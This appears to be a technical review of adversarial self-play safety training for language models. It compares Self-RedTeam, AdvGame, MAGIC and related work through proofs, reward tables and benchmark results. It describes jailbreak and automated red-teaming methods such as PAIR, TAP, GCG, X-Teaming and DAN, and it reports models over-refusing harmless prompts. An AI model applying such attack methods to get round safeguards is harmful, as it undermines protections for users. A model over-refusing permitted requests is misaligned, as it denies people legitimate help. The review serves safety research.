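Step 1 fails if the defender can lose points by refusing. In the small attack game at the start of this report, refusing a harmless request lost a point, and the equilibrium defender answered half of the harmful requests. The full Self-RedTeam reward avoids this when $r_{\text{harm}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{refusal}}$, because a refusal then always scores above zero and a harmful response always scores below zero. With equal weights, as in the table, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt scores 0, so a guarantee of non-negative scores doesn't rule out such an answer.

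The theorem also promises nothing about usefulness. A defender that refuses every request already responds safely to every prompt.

### From average scores to single responses

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models sample their responses. For a defender that samples, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness.

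For example, suppose the best possible score on prompt P is 0, while a good answer to prompt Q scores 1. The defender refuses P, and answers Q well half the time and harmfully the other half. The attacker always sends P. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though half the defender's answers to Q would be harmful. Those answers don't lower the defender's score because the attacker never sends Q.

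Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has a fallback response, such as a refusal, that scores at least zero. At equilibrium, every response the defender might give then scores at least zero, because if one scored less, the defender could do better by giving the fallback instead.

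This proof holds for any model that always gives a highest-scoring response, whatever the attacker's reward is and even if there is no attacker. Paulus and colleagues similarly observe that in the idealised version of their game, the defender's best policy doesn't depend on what the attacker does.

The reason to use an attacker is therefore practical, since training can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts and the attacker helps decide which ones. A good attacker would concentrate on prompts the defender still gets wrong, but neither theorem shows that a trained attacker will find them.

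### Testing the assumptions

Both guarantees rely on the judge being right, because the theorems define "safe" as a score of at least zero from the judge. If the judge wrongly approves a harmful response, a defender at equilibrium may give that response every time.

**The theorem assumes that the game is zero-sum.** Self-RedTeam also rewards both players for following the required format and rewards the attacker for keeping the seed's label. These terms don't cancel between the players, so the game as a whole is not zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat the extra terms as limits on which policies each player may use. For instance, the attacker must still be able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. Within those limits the payoff is still zero-sum, and they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged.

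The proof doesn't carry over directly to a defender that may not refuse harmless prompts, because step 1 relies on a defender that refuses everything. One can repair the proof by changing the defender's response only on prompts where it scores below zero, provided the rules allow some safe response to each of them. The result then covers only prompts that a permitted attacker could send.

Real training also replaces the strict limits with penalties. Liu and colleagues argue that the resulting error is bounded if the penalties are large enough. They take the defender's near-perfect record during training as a sign that the penalties are large enough, but that record is against the current attacker, and a stronger attacker might do better.

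The KL penalty also keeps the best defender from completely ruling out any response that the reference policy might give, because that defender gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If refusing a harmful prompt had that advantage, but the reference policy complied 99% of the time and refused 1% of the time, the best penalised defender would still comply about 0.4% of the time.

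Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by training each player in turn while freezing the other.

Zheng and colleagues prove convergence, with a duality gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. However, their result applies to the average of all past policies and assumes that each player optimises perfectly in every round. It also assumes that both players start by giving equal probability to every possible text, so a language model would have to start by producing gibberish.

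*DACE* (2026) describes how the attacker instead tends to settle on a few kinds of attack that earn high rewards, and the defender tends to become vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to resist. The paper measures this forgetting as the average rise in the success rate of attacks from an earlier point in training.

An approximate equilibrium still gives a weaker guarantee. If the duality gap is $\varepsilon$, the same argument shows that the defender's average score on any prompt is at least $-\varepsilon$. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the defender's safe responses to some prompt are all refusals. The defender could then respond unsafely to that prompt at most 10% of the time. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would still have about a 65% chance of success. As in the preference game, nobody can calculate the gap for a real model.

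**The attacker can send any prompt.** Step 2 assumes the attacker can send $x_0$, whatever $x_0$ is. But trained attackers only rewrite seeds from a dataset, and the KL penalty further limits the prompts they write. The defender loses no points for responding badly to a prompt the attacker can't write.

### What "provably robust" can mean

Natasha Jaques, a co-author of the Self-RedTeam paper, described the game in a 2025 talk, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, as "at least pointing us in the right direction" towards a provably safe model. This is a fair description, because the theorem identifies a goal for training and shows that a model that reached it would be safe by the judge's standard.

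No trained model can yet be called "provably robust", because nobody has shown that any model is at equilibrium or within a known distance of it. Jaques also told the audience that co-training forces the attacker to find more diverse attacks and eventually cover the whole attack space. That claim needs support from experiments, because the theorem doesn't establish it.

### Choosing the attacker's reward

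The subgame-perfect guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's reward, so developers can choose whichever reward produces the most useful attacker. They can therefore avoid a zero-sum reward, which Paulus and colleagues object to because it gives the attacker credit for gibberish.

Paulus and colleagues call a safe answer on a related subject a deflection. Under the judge's instructions for harmful requests, unreadable text and direct answers score 0–2 out of 10, plain refusals 3–5, and excellent deflections 8–10. A zero-sum attacker would receive the negative of the defender's score. AdvGame instead swaps the standards, rewarding the attacker when the defender complies on harmful seeds or deflects on harmless ones.

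The table below uses deflection scores from that scale and made-up compliance scores on a similar one:

| Seed | Defender's response | Defender's score | Zero-sum attacker | Reward-swapped attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Complies | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Harmful | Deflects | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Complies | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Harmless | Deflects | 1 | −1 | 9 |
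| Harmless | Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the zero-sum attacker, a gibberish reply from the defender is as good as any other result on a harmful seed and the best result on a harmless one. It could therefore focus on confusing the defender and never learn to disguise a request. The reward-swapped attacker earns a reward of 9 only by misleading the defender about the kind of request it has received.

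This is a good argument against reversing AdvGame's scores, but it applies less well to Self-RedTeam. A safety classifier would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. In the earlier table, that counts as a safe answer, so on a harmless prompt the defender would earn 2 and the attacker would lose 2. A different weakness of Self-RedTeam is that its game reward gives the defender no reason to write a good answer instead of a useless but safe one. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues needed extra fine-tuning to protect the quality of conversation.

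AdvGame learns from comparisons. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, and the defender writes two responses to each version that keeps the seed's meaning. The judge picks the better response in each pair. It then compares the two winning responses to decide which version of the seed was the better attack, so each attack is judged by the better of the defender's two responses to it. If only one version keeps the seed's meaning, that version wins automatically.

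Both players can then use the DPO loss. For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, it is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$w$ and $l$ are responses to the same prompt for the defender, and rewrites of the same seed for the attacker. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the reference policy. A second version of AdvGame uses the squared IPO loss, which doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption. The main versions of both generate text using a running average of each model's recent weights, which changes more slowly than the latest model and makes training steadier.

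Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a single equilibrium when the policies work like lookup tables. But the defender in that equilibrium knows the original seed and its label, while a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If that prompt could have come from either a harmful or a harmless seed, the real defender has to guess which, as in the small game at the start of the report.

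OpenAI has also moved away from a strictly zero-sum game. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that trains alongside a varied group of defenders. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack and nothing for an invalid one, while the defenders have to resist the attack and also finish their original task. If a defender resists the attack but fails at its task, both sides do badly.

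### One model or two

Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Liu and colleagues chose this partly because training two models would double the memory needed or complicate the process. Their method needs no more memory than training only the defender, though it takes 44–48% longer, before any extra fine-tuning. They also want the model to find and correct its own blind spots instead of adapting too closely to an outside attacker.

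Wen and colleagues object that the two roles have opposite goals, so training one inevitably interferes with the other. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by normalising the rewards separately for each role, a step they found critical. In theory, one model could keep the roles fully separate, since its instructions specify which one it is playing, but it is unclear how well a real network does this.

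*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) compares the changes that attacker training and defender training would make to the same parameters of a Qwen model, and finds that the changes conflict. It proposes giving each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights, so that training one role can't directly alter the other's weights. Adapters need much less memory than a second full model. However, less interference in training doesn't by itself show that the defender ends up safer.

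Paulus and colleagues make the more basic objection that a model able to write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues accept that the attacker role creates a risk of misuse. They recommend blocking the attacker's prompt format with instructions and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs with separate classifiers.

The defender's caution can also spread to the attacker. In Self-RedTeam, attackers based on Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 25% of the attacks in a sample of 4,527, while attackers based on Qwen models refused about 0.1% or less. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's existing tendency to refuse, and results from systems with separate attacker and defender models support this explanation. Wen and colleagues also found that Llama often refused when they used it as a separate attacker, so they first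 trained their attackers on examples. Paulus and colleagues used a version of Llama with its refusal behaviour removed.

Sharing a model therefore isn't the root cause of the problem, but it makes the problem harder to fix, because removing the attacker's refusals also removes the defender's. When Liu and colleagues started from a version of Llama without refusals, the attacker's refusal rate fell to 7%, but the defender had to relearn safety almost from scratch.

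Comparisons between the full systems don't settle the dispute, because the systems also differ in other ways. Even the version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam differs from it in both the attacker's reward and the number of models. A fair test would train a one-model version and a two-model version with the same rewards, judge and seeds, then attack both defenders equally hard.

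## How much a co-trained attacker adds to safety training

A defender trained in an attack game usually resists attacks much better than the model it started from. But that improvement combines the effects of reinforcement learning on safety prompts, practice on disguised requests, and an attacker that keeps learning. Only the last requires a game. To measure its contribution, researchers need to train a second defender with the same starting model, judge, reward and amount of training, but without an attacker that keeps learning.

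Three systems offer something close to that comparison: Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, and MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues built with separate attacker and defender models. All three train on plain requests from WildJailbreak. This dataset also contains requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of these jailbreak-style requests are harmful and some are harmless, so they can test both attack success and over-refusal.

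### Self-play compared with training on plain requests

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B in several ways. In the table, "fine-tuning" means their added training on example answers, and DAN is a set of jailbreak prompts collected from real use.

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | DAN attack success | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 36.9 |
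| Defender-only | 51.4% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 21.0 |
| Defender-only with fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 1.2% | 35.5 |
| Self-play with fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 3.1% | 38.1 |
| Self-play without written reasoning | 30.8% | 8.2% | 5.2% | 37.7 |

With fine-tuning, self-play lowers attack success on WildJailbreak by 37 points. Defender-only training lowers it by 24, so the co-trained attacker adds about 13 points, a little over a third of the total. The two methods tie on DAN. The self-play model also refuses slightly more harmless prompts.

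Without fine-tuning, self-play adds 24 points on WildJailbreak and 8 on DAN. The fine-tuning therefore preserves conversational ability but removes some of the safety gain, and nearly all of that loss occurs in the self-play model.

The fall in AlpacaEval from 36.9 to 21.0 probably comes from requiring the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which the starting model had not learned to do. Liu and colleagues instead blame training on the game's reward alone, but defender-only training causes almost the same fall, and self-play without written reasoning causes none. Wen and colleagues also found that requiring written reasoning reduced the defender's general capability, so they required it only of the attacker. However, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained by self-play without written reasoning refused 47% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, compared with 6% for the full system.

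The comparison also favours self-play because of what each model practised on. The self-play defender saw some rewritten requests, while the defender-only model, by Liu and colleagues' description of the data, saw only plain ones. The test then used jailbreak-style requests. During training, the defender-only model soon reached a near-perfect safety score on its own prompts, which Liu and colleagues interpret as overfitting to static attacks. Practice on any disguised requests, including the ready-made ones in WildJailbreak, might have helped it. The 13 points therefore combine the benefits of seeing disguised requests and of training against an attacker that adapts.

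### When the attacker stops learning

An experiment with AdvGame comes closer to separating these two benefits. Paulus and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that learned as usual and another against an attacker rewarded only for correctly formatted output, not for successful attacks. The second attacker still rewrote every request. We call it "frozen," although its formatting improved.

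The table compares the two on Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench here means a fixed collection of attacks that researchers had already generated against other models. The "moving average" is AdvGame's running average of recent weights.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Learning attacker, no moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
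| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

On HarmBench, training against the frozen attacker produced almost all of the improvement, and the remaining difference of 0.4 points is too small to mean much. On WildJailbreak, it produced 53 of the 61 points of improvement. Training against the learning attacker still roughly halved the remaining attack success rate, from 16.6% to 8.5%, which would matter in a deployed system. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of that difference another run would reproduce.

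Paulus and colleagues report that usefulness stayed the same with the frozen attacker, but they do not discuss over-refusal in this comparison.

The moving average mattered much more than the attacker's learning. Removing the average raised attack success by 15 points on HarmBench and 41 on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model generating its own training data from its latest weights overfits to recent changes, and that averaging smooths this out.

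The effect of the moving average reversed when AdvGame used GRPO, so it is not a general rule for attack games. With GRPO, the moving average raised attack success from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. AdvGame's main version learns from pairs of responses and tolerates data from a slightly older model, while GRPO did better with fresh data.

The GRPO version is also the closest to Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench it scored 14.9%, against 16.8% for Self-RedTeam and 4.7% for the main version of AdvGame. Most of AdvGame's lead on that test therefore comes from how it learns from the judge's verdicts, and at most 2 points come from using two models and a different attacker reward. On WildJailbreak the GRPO version scored 22.3%, roughly midway between Self-RedTeam's 41.1% and the main version's 8.5%.

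### A gain in usefulness

MAGIC's results show that attack success alone can be a misleading measure of what the attacker contributes. Wen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on plain requests, against a frozen attacker, and against attackers that learned. They first trained both the frozen attacker and the attacker in the full version of MAGIC on examples of rewritten requests. A simpler version skipped this step and started with a copy of Llama with its refusals removed. XSTest contains plain harmless questions that sound harmful.

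| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 0.8% | 9.2% | 24.2 |
| Plain requests | 7.3% | 48.8% | 3.6% | 9.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 2.8% | 32.0% | 25.6% | 19.3 |
| Learning attacker, unprepared | 4.1% | 16.0% | 12.4% | 25.7 |
| Learning attacker, prepared (full MAGIC) | 28.1% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 24.1 |

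Training against the frozen attacker produced the defender with the lowest attack success rate. Full MAGIC let through ten times as many attacks, but it refused far fewer harmless prompts and gave better ordinary answers. In a summary for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Wen and colleagues say MAGIC improves resistance to harmful prompts while largely preserving usefulness. That is accurate relative to the untrained model, but relative to training against a frozen attacker, MAGIC improves usefulness and weakens resistance.

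The model trained on plain requests answered nearly every harmless XSTest question but refused about half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Its training included no harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wen and colleagues conclude that it learned to refuse such requests by default.

It is hard to tell whether full MAGIC is better than the frozen-attacker version or only less cautious. A crude check is to add the two error rates on jailbreak-style prompts, counting a successful attack and a needless refusal equally. On Llama, the two versions nearly tie, with totals of 34.8 points for the frozen attacker and 32.5 for full MAGIC. On Qwen2.5-7B, the frozen attacker does slightly better, with 21.1 against 23.0. The version whose attacker learns but was not prepared beforehand does much better on Llama, with a total of 20.1, but its attacker also started from a different model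 than the frozen attacker did.

A developer could also make a defender less cautious by changing the reward. Wen and colleagues set the reward for safety at 1 and the reward for refusing correctly at 0.5. Suppose the defender thinks a request is harmful with probability $p$, and it must either refuse or comply fully. Its expected rewards are

$$\text{refuse: } 0.5 + p, \qquad \text{comply: } 1.5 - 3p$$

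so refusing pays whenever $p$ is above 25%. Raising the refusal reward to 1 moves the threshold to 33%. A convincing test would vary this reward in the frozen-attacker version until it refused as few harmless prompts as full MAGIC, and then compare attack success.

The figures for MAGIC also vary. In Wen and colleagues' main results, the Llama model has an attack success rate of 14.7% on WildJailbreak and refuses 3.2% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts. By those figures, co-training is clearly ahead of the frozen attacker. The untrained model scores the same in both sets of results, so a change of test does not easily explain the difference. The 13-point gap between the two reports of MAGIC is about as large as the gain from self-play on Qwen2.5-14B.

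AdvGame has a similar problem with over-refusal on Llama. Its defender refused 30% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts, up from 1% before training, compared with under 6% on Qwen. Paulus and colleagues blame a weak attacker, arguing that one based on Llama produces too narrow a range of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the defender gets too little practice answering them. Wen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since preparing the attacker cut needless refusals from 16.0% to 4.4%. Paulus and colleagues also mention a simpler remedy, adding a varied set of harmless jailbreak-style prompts to the training data. They left it out to study the game on its own, but if it works, a fixed dataset could provide much of the benefit that MAGIC gets from a learning attacker.

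A comparison with defences that use no attacker model also suggests that the advantage is mainly in usefulness. Paulus and colleagues tested two methods that train a model through its internal activations, known as RR and LAT:

| Defence | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 7.3% | 6.9% | 1.0% | 51.6% | 22.1 |
| LAT | 7.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 32.0% | 20.7 |
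| AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 30.1% | 41.0 |

AdvGame matches the other two defences on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and gives much better ordinary answers, as measured by Arena-Hard. It does very badly on DAN, where training lowered attack success only from 49.3% to 42.0%. AdvGame started from Llama-3.1-8B, a later model than the Llama-3-8B used for the other defences, which may explain part of its advantage in usefulness.

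### The results side by side

Each cell in this table lists results for the untrained model, the model trained without a live opponent, and the co-trained model, in that order. Both measures use jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak.

| System and model | Opponent in the comparison run | Attack success (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | None, plain requests | 74.2 → 50.5 → 37.2 | 0.8 → 1.2 → 3.1 |
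| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | None, plain requests | 70.1 → 2.4 → 19.8 | 0.8 → 50.4 → 3.2 |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | None, plain requests | 65.9 → 7.3 → 28.1 | 0.8 → 48.8 → 4.4 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen attacker | 69.6 → 16.6 → 8.5 | 0.0 → – → 5.6 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | Frozen attacker | 70.1 → 12.7 → 19.8 | 0.8 → 8.4 → 3.2 |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | Frozen attacker | 65.9 → 2.8 → 28.1 | 0.8 → 32.0 → 4.4 |

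After training on plain requests, Liu and colleagues' model answered half of the harmful jailbreak-style prompts and almost all of the harmless ones, so adding a live attacker in Self-RedTeam appears to improve safety. Wen and colleagues' models, also trained on plain requests, refused nearly all of the harmful prompts but also about half of the harmless ones. In MAGIC, the live attacker therefore appears to improve usefulness.

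Several differences in training could explain this. MAGIC has no KL penalty, while Self-RedTeam has a small one. MAGIC also uses a larger learning rate, and its judge counts "controversial" responses as harmful, so it pushes the defender harder towards refusal. These settings have nothing to do with the attacker, yet they largely determine what the attacker seems to contribute. (One of Wen and colleagues' tables gives 12.7% instead of 2.4% for Qwen trained on plain requests, but the high refusal rate is the same in both.)

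Compared with a frozen attacker, a learning attacker lowered attack success by 8 points in AdvGame but raised it by 7 points in MAGIC, on the same starting model. Over-refusal figures for AdvGame's frozen-attacker run would help show whether its gain also came with more refusals of harmless requests.

### Attacks that adapt to the defender

Testing with fixed prompts can make a defence look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can try something else after a failure. All three groups therefore ran adaptive attacks. They compared co-trained models with untrained models and other defences, so their results show the effect of the whole training process but not how much the learning attacker contributed.

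Paulus and colleagues report the largest improvements. PAIR and TAP are automated attacks in which a language model revises readable prompts, while GCG uses the defender's weights to search for text that is often unreadable. On Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

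AdvGame does best against readable attacks, the kind its attacker produces. It does slightly worse than Self-RedTeam against GCG attacks, a quarter of which still succeed.

Attacks spread over several turns of conversation are much harder to stop. X-Teaming uses language models to plan and carry out such attacks. Liu and colleagues measured its success before and after Self-RedTeam training:

- Qwen2.5-3B: 88% before and 62% after
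- Qwen2.5-7B: 88% before and 80% after
- Qwen2.5-14B: 76% before and 66% after

Wen and colleagues ran a version of X-Teaming with ten planned conversations for each of 158 harmful requests. At least one of the ten succeeded for 95% of requests against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B and for 85% against MAGIC. Individual conversations succeeded 51% of the time before training and 43% after. The defender had trained on single rewritten prompts, and only a modest part of the protection it gained carried over to longer conversations.

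MAGIC improved more against single-turn adaptive attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 25% and TAP's from 64% to 36%. But on Llama, a simple defence called Self-Eval did almost as well. It has an untrained model check its own response and block it if it seems harmful. PAIR succeeded 21.6% of the time against Self-Eval and 20.9% against MAGIC, while TAP succeeded 28.1% and 24.7% of the time. With 320 requests, neither difference is clear. MAGIC had a wider lead against one stronger attack, which succeeded 26.6% of the time against MAGIC and 35.3% against Self-Eval. MAGIC also did much better than Self-Eval on Qwen, and Self-Eval requires an extra check for each response.

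For these tests, Wen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge instead of Qwen3Guard, which they had used in training. On plain HarmBench requests, the untrained Qwen model's attack success rate was about 25% with either judge. After training, it was 1.9% with Qwen3Guard and 13.4% with GPT-4o. Some of MAGIC's gain on the fixed benchmarks may therefore be specific to the judge used in training.

### Retests by other groups

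Paulus et al. and Wen et al. retested the Qwen models that Liu et al. released, and most of the improvement held up. On WildJailbreak, both groups found that Self-RedTeam cut attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from about 70% to between 41% and 44%. Neither group reproduced the improvement on DAN, where Liu et al. report a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus et al. measured 36.3% both before and after training, and Wen et al. measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after. The groups used different judges, and the released model may differ from the one in Liu et al.'s paper.

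Results for Llama-3.1-8B disagree more seriously, especially on usefulness:

| Measure | Liu and colleagues, before → after | Paulus and colleagues, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 24.7 → 21.4 | 29.9 → 13.1 |
| Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | 1.6% → 6.4% | 1.2% → 27.2% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 7.6% → 5.1% | 15.6% → 24.4% |

Liu and colleagues had not released their Llama version, so Paulus and colleagues trained their own with the public code and tested that instead. They also used GPT-4o as the safety judge and asked it about harmfulness instead of refusal. Different tests can explain why the two groups' starting scores differ, but do not easily explain why AlpacaEval scores fell by 3 points in one case and 17 in the other.

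The retrained model may have started from the version of Llama with its refusals removed, which could explain its low AlpacaEval score. Its other scores are much closer to that version's than to ordinary Llama's. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, it scored 64.8, compared with 65.5 for the version without refusals and 69.3 for ordinary Llama. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the scores were 60.9, 59.8 and 71.7. When Liu and colleagues started from the version without refusals, their trained model scored only 16.3 on AlpacaEval and refused 19% of harmless jailbreak-style prompts. Leaving out the optional fine-tuning could also have lowered the AlpacaEval score. Paulus and colleagues do not say that they did either, so the cause is uncertain. Their Llama result is weak evidence about the model that Liu and colleagues reported, but it suggests that Self-RedTeam's usefulness is sensitive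 to how others run it.

Studies also disagree about LAT, which is not a game. Liu and colleagues found that a Llama-3.1-8B model with LAT answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues found that a publicly released LAT model based on Llama-3-8B answered 62%.

### Training cost

Training with Self-RedTeam takes fairly little compute. Most runs took two to four hours on four Nvidia H200 processors. The attacker's turns add 50% more training samples, which explains most of the extra time compared with defender-only training. With the added fine-tuning, the two methods took about the same time on Llama, at 3 hours 32 minutes for self-play and 3 hours 35 minutes for defender-only training.

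AdvGame got better results than Self-RedTeam but used roughly 50 to 100 times as much compute, running 16 H200s for up to 48 hours (up to 768 processor-hours). MAGIC used four processors for each player, and its attacker needed training before the game began.

Paulus and colleagues accept that training two models takes more compute, but point out that the developer also gets an attacker that can test other models. With ten tries per request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded against the untrained Qwen2.5-7B 56% of the time, somewhat more often than PAIR or TAP. A developer who wants only a safer defender can use less compute by having a fully frozen attacker write its prompts once, before training starts, and reusing them for every later model.

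## Whether trained attackers stay diverse, and whether diversity helps

The main argument for a live attacker is that, unlike a fixed set of attack prompts, it should keep finding attacks the defender has not faced. The fourth premise, that the opponents in training represent those the model will face in use, depends on this. However, a reward for winning gives the attacker no obvious reason to keep searching, because repeating one successful attack earns the same reward as finding a hundred different ones.

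### Two opposite reports

Liu and colleagues report the more encouraging result, that Self-RedTeam's self-play attacker wrote prompts that were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. They measured diversity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The prompts from the attacker facing a fixed defender were varied at first but later converged on a few patterns, even when the requests it was rewriting had little in common. Liu and colleagues argue that when a defender learns to block an attack, the attacker stops being rewarded for it, which pushes the attacker to try something new.

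*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study from June 2026, found that a co-trained attacker can collapse too. Its system, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone and then updates attacker and defender in turn, using GRPO for both. The attacker became very effective but tended to settle on a narrow set of strategies. The table gives attack success rates for the resulting defenders, all based on Qwen2.5-7B:

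| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |

With the larger attacker, training removed three quarters of the successful attacks on HarmBench but less than 40% of those on DAN, whose prompts are unlike the ones in training. According to the paper, the narrow range of attacks "may explain" this weakness. That is plausible but untested, because no run used a more varied attacker.

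Another possible explanation is that AdvGRPO's defender is less cautious than AdvGame's. The version trained with the 7B attacker answered 95.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 81.2% for AdvGame. The attacker's strength may also matter, as well as its variety. When co-training began with an untrained attacker, DAN success averaged 29.4% over three runs, compared with 22.9% for the full method, although the runs varied by about six points. The AdvGame figures also come from Paulus and colleagues' own tests, in which the untrained model had a different starting score on WildJailbreak (69.6%).

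The Microsoft team tried two remedies that make the attacker's choice of each token less predictable. One slightly improved variety but was hard to tune. The other kept the token choices varied but left the dominant strategy unchanged, which makes sense because an attacker can word the same strategy in many ways. The paper suggests rewarding new strategies directly, giving the attacker several different sets of instructions, or adding outside attacks to the defender's training.

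### Measuring the loss

In November 2026, Tava, in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), reproduced the narrowing in three runs with a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender. The measure, attack diversity retention (ADR), compares the trained attacker with the same model before training. Each version writes eight attacks on each of 26 test requests. For a request $b$, $d_b$ is the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of attacks, and

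$$\mathrm{ADR} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}$$

Suppose an untrained attacker writes three attacks on one request, and the pairwise distances between them are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which average 0.20. After training, its three attacks are 0.14, 0.12 and 0.10 apart, which average 0.12. On a second request, the average falls from 0.24 to 0.21. The ADR is $(0.12 + 0.21)/(0.20 + 0.24) = 0.75$, so the spread of the attacks has fallen by a quarter. Tava chose 0.75 as the threshold for a clear reduction.

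After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the three attackers had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial spread. Their first attack succeeded against the original defender on 85%, 58% and 77% of test requests, up from 4%, 0% and 0%.

Part of the fall comes from longer prompts, whose embeddings tend to be closer together even before training. Attacks roughly doubled in length in two of the runs. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the figures were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is still a fall, though a smaller one.

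Two of the attackers became more varied before declining, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 in the first two updates, and no run met Tava's criterion after 8 or 16 updates. Someone running a shorter study could easily have concluded that co-training preserves variety. Tava chose the stopping point after seeing the spread fall below the threshold, so the error margins somewhat understate the uncertainty in the final figures.

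ADR does not count strategies, so two runs can have the same ADR even if one relies much more on a single kind of attack. An automatic classifier sorted the successful attacks into seven kinds. By the last update, the most common kind made up 79% of successful attacks in the first run and 32% in the third, though both runs had an ADR of 0.63.

### Why the attacks converge

A second study that month, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause. It compared ordinary co-training with one run where the defender was frozen and another where the attacker learned at half the usual rate. Success here means the share of all test attacks that worked against the untrained defender.

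| Run | Spread kept, iteration 12 | Spread kept, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

An attacker trained against a frozen defender still lost variety, and did so about six iterations sooner than one trained against a learning defender. This counts against the hypothesis that a learning defender causes the narrowing by leaving fewer attacks that work.

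Halving the learning rate delayed the loss of spread further, partly because the attacker improved more slowly. Among checkpoints where 40–50% of attacks succeeded, the half-rate attacker had kept 75% of its spread on average, compared with 93% for the co-trained attacker and 68% for the attacker facing a frozen defender.

Tava mainly suspects the reward, which is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. GRPO compares each attack's reward with the average for the same request. Suppose one pattern succeeds 35% of the time and everything else succeeds 21% of the time, which is about the gap midway through the co-trained run. If half the attacks follow the pattern, the average success rate is 28%, so the pattern is 7 points above average and training makes it more common. Once 90% of attacks follow it, the average is 33.6%. The pattern is then only 1.4 points above average, while the alternatives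 are 12.6 points below, so training mainly suppresses the alternatives. About a fifth of them still succeed, but the reward doesn't depend on how much an attack differs from the others.

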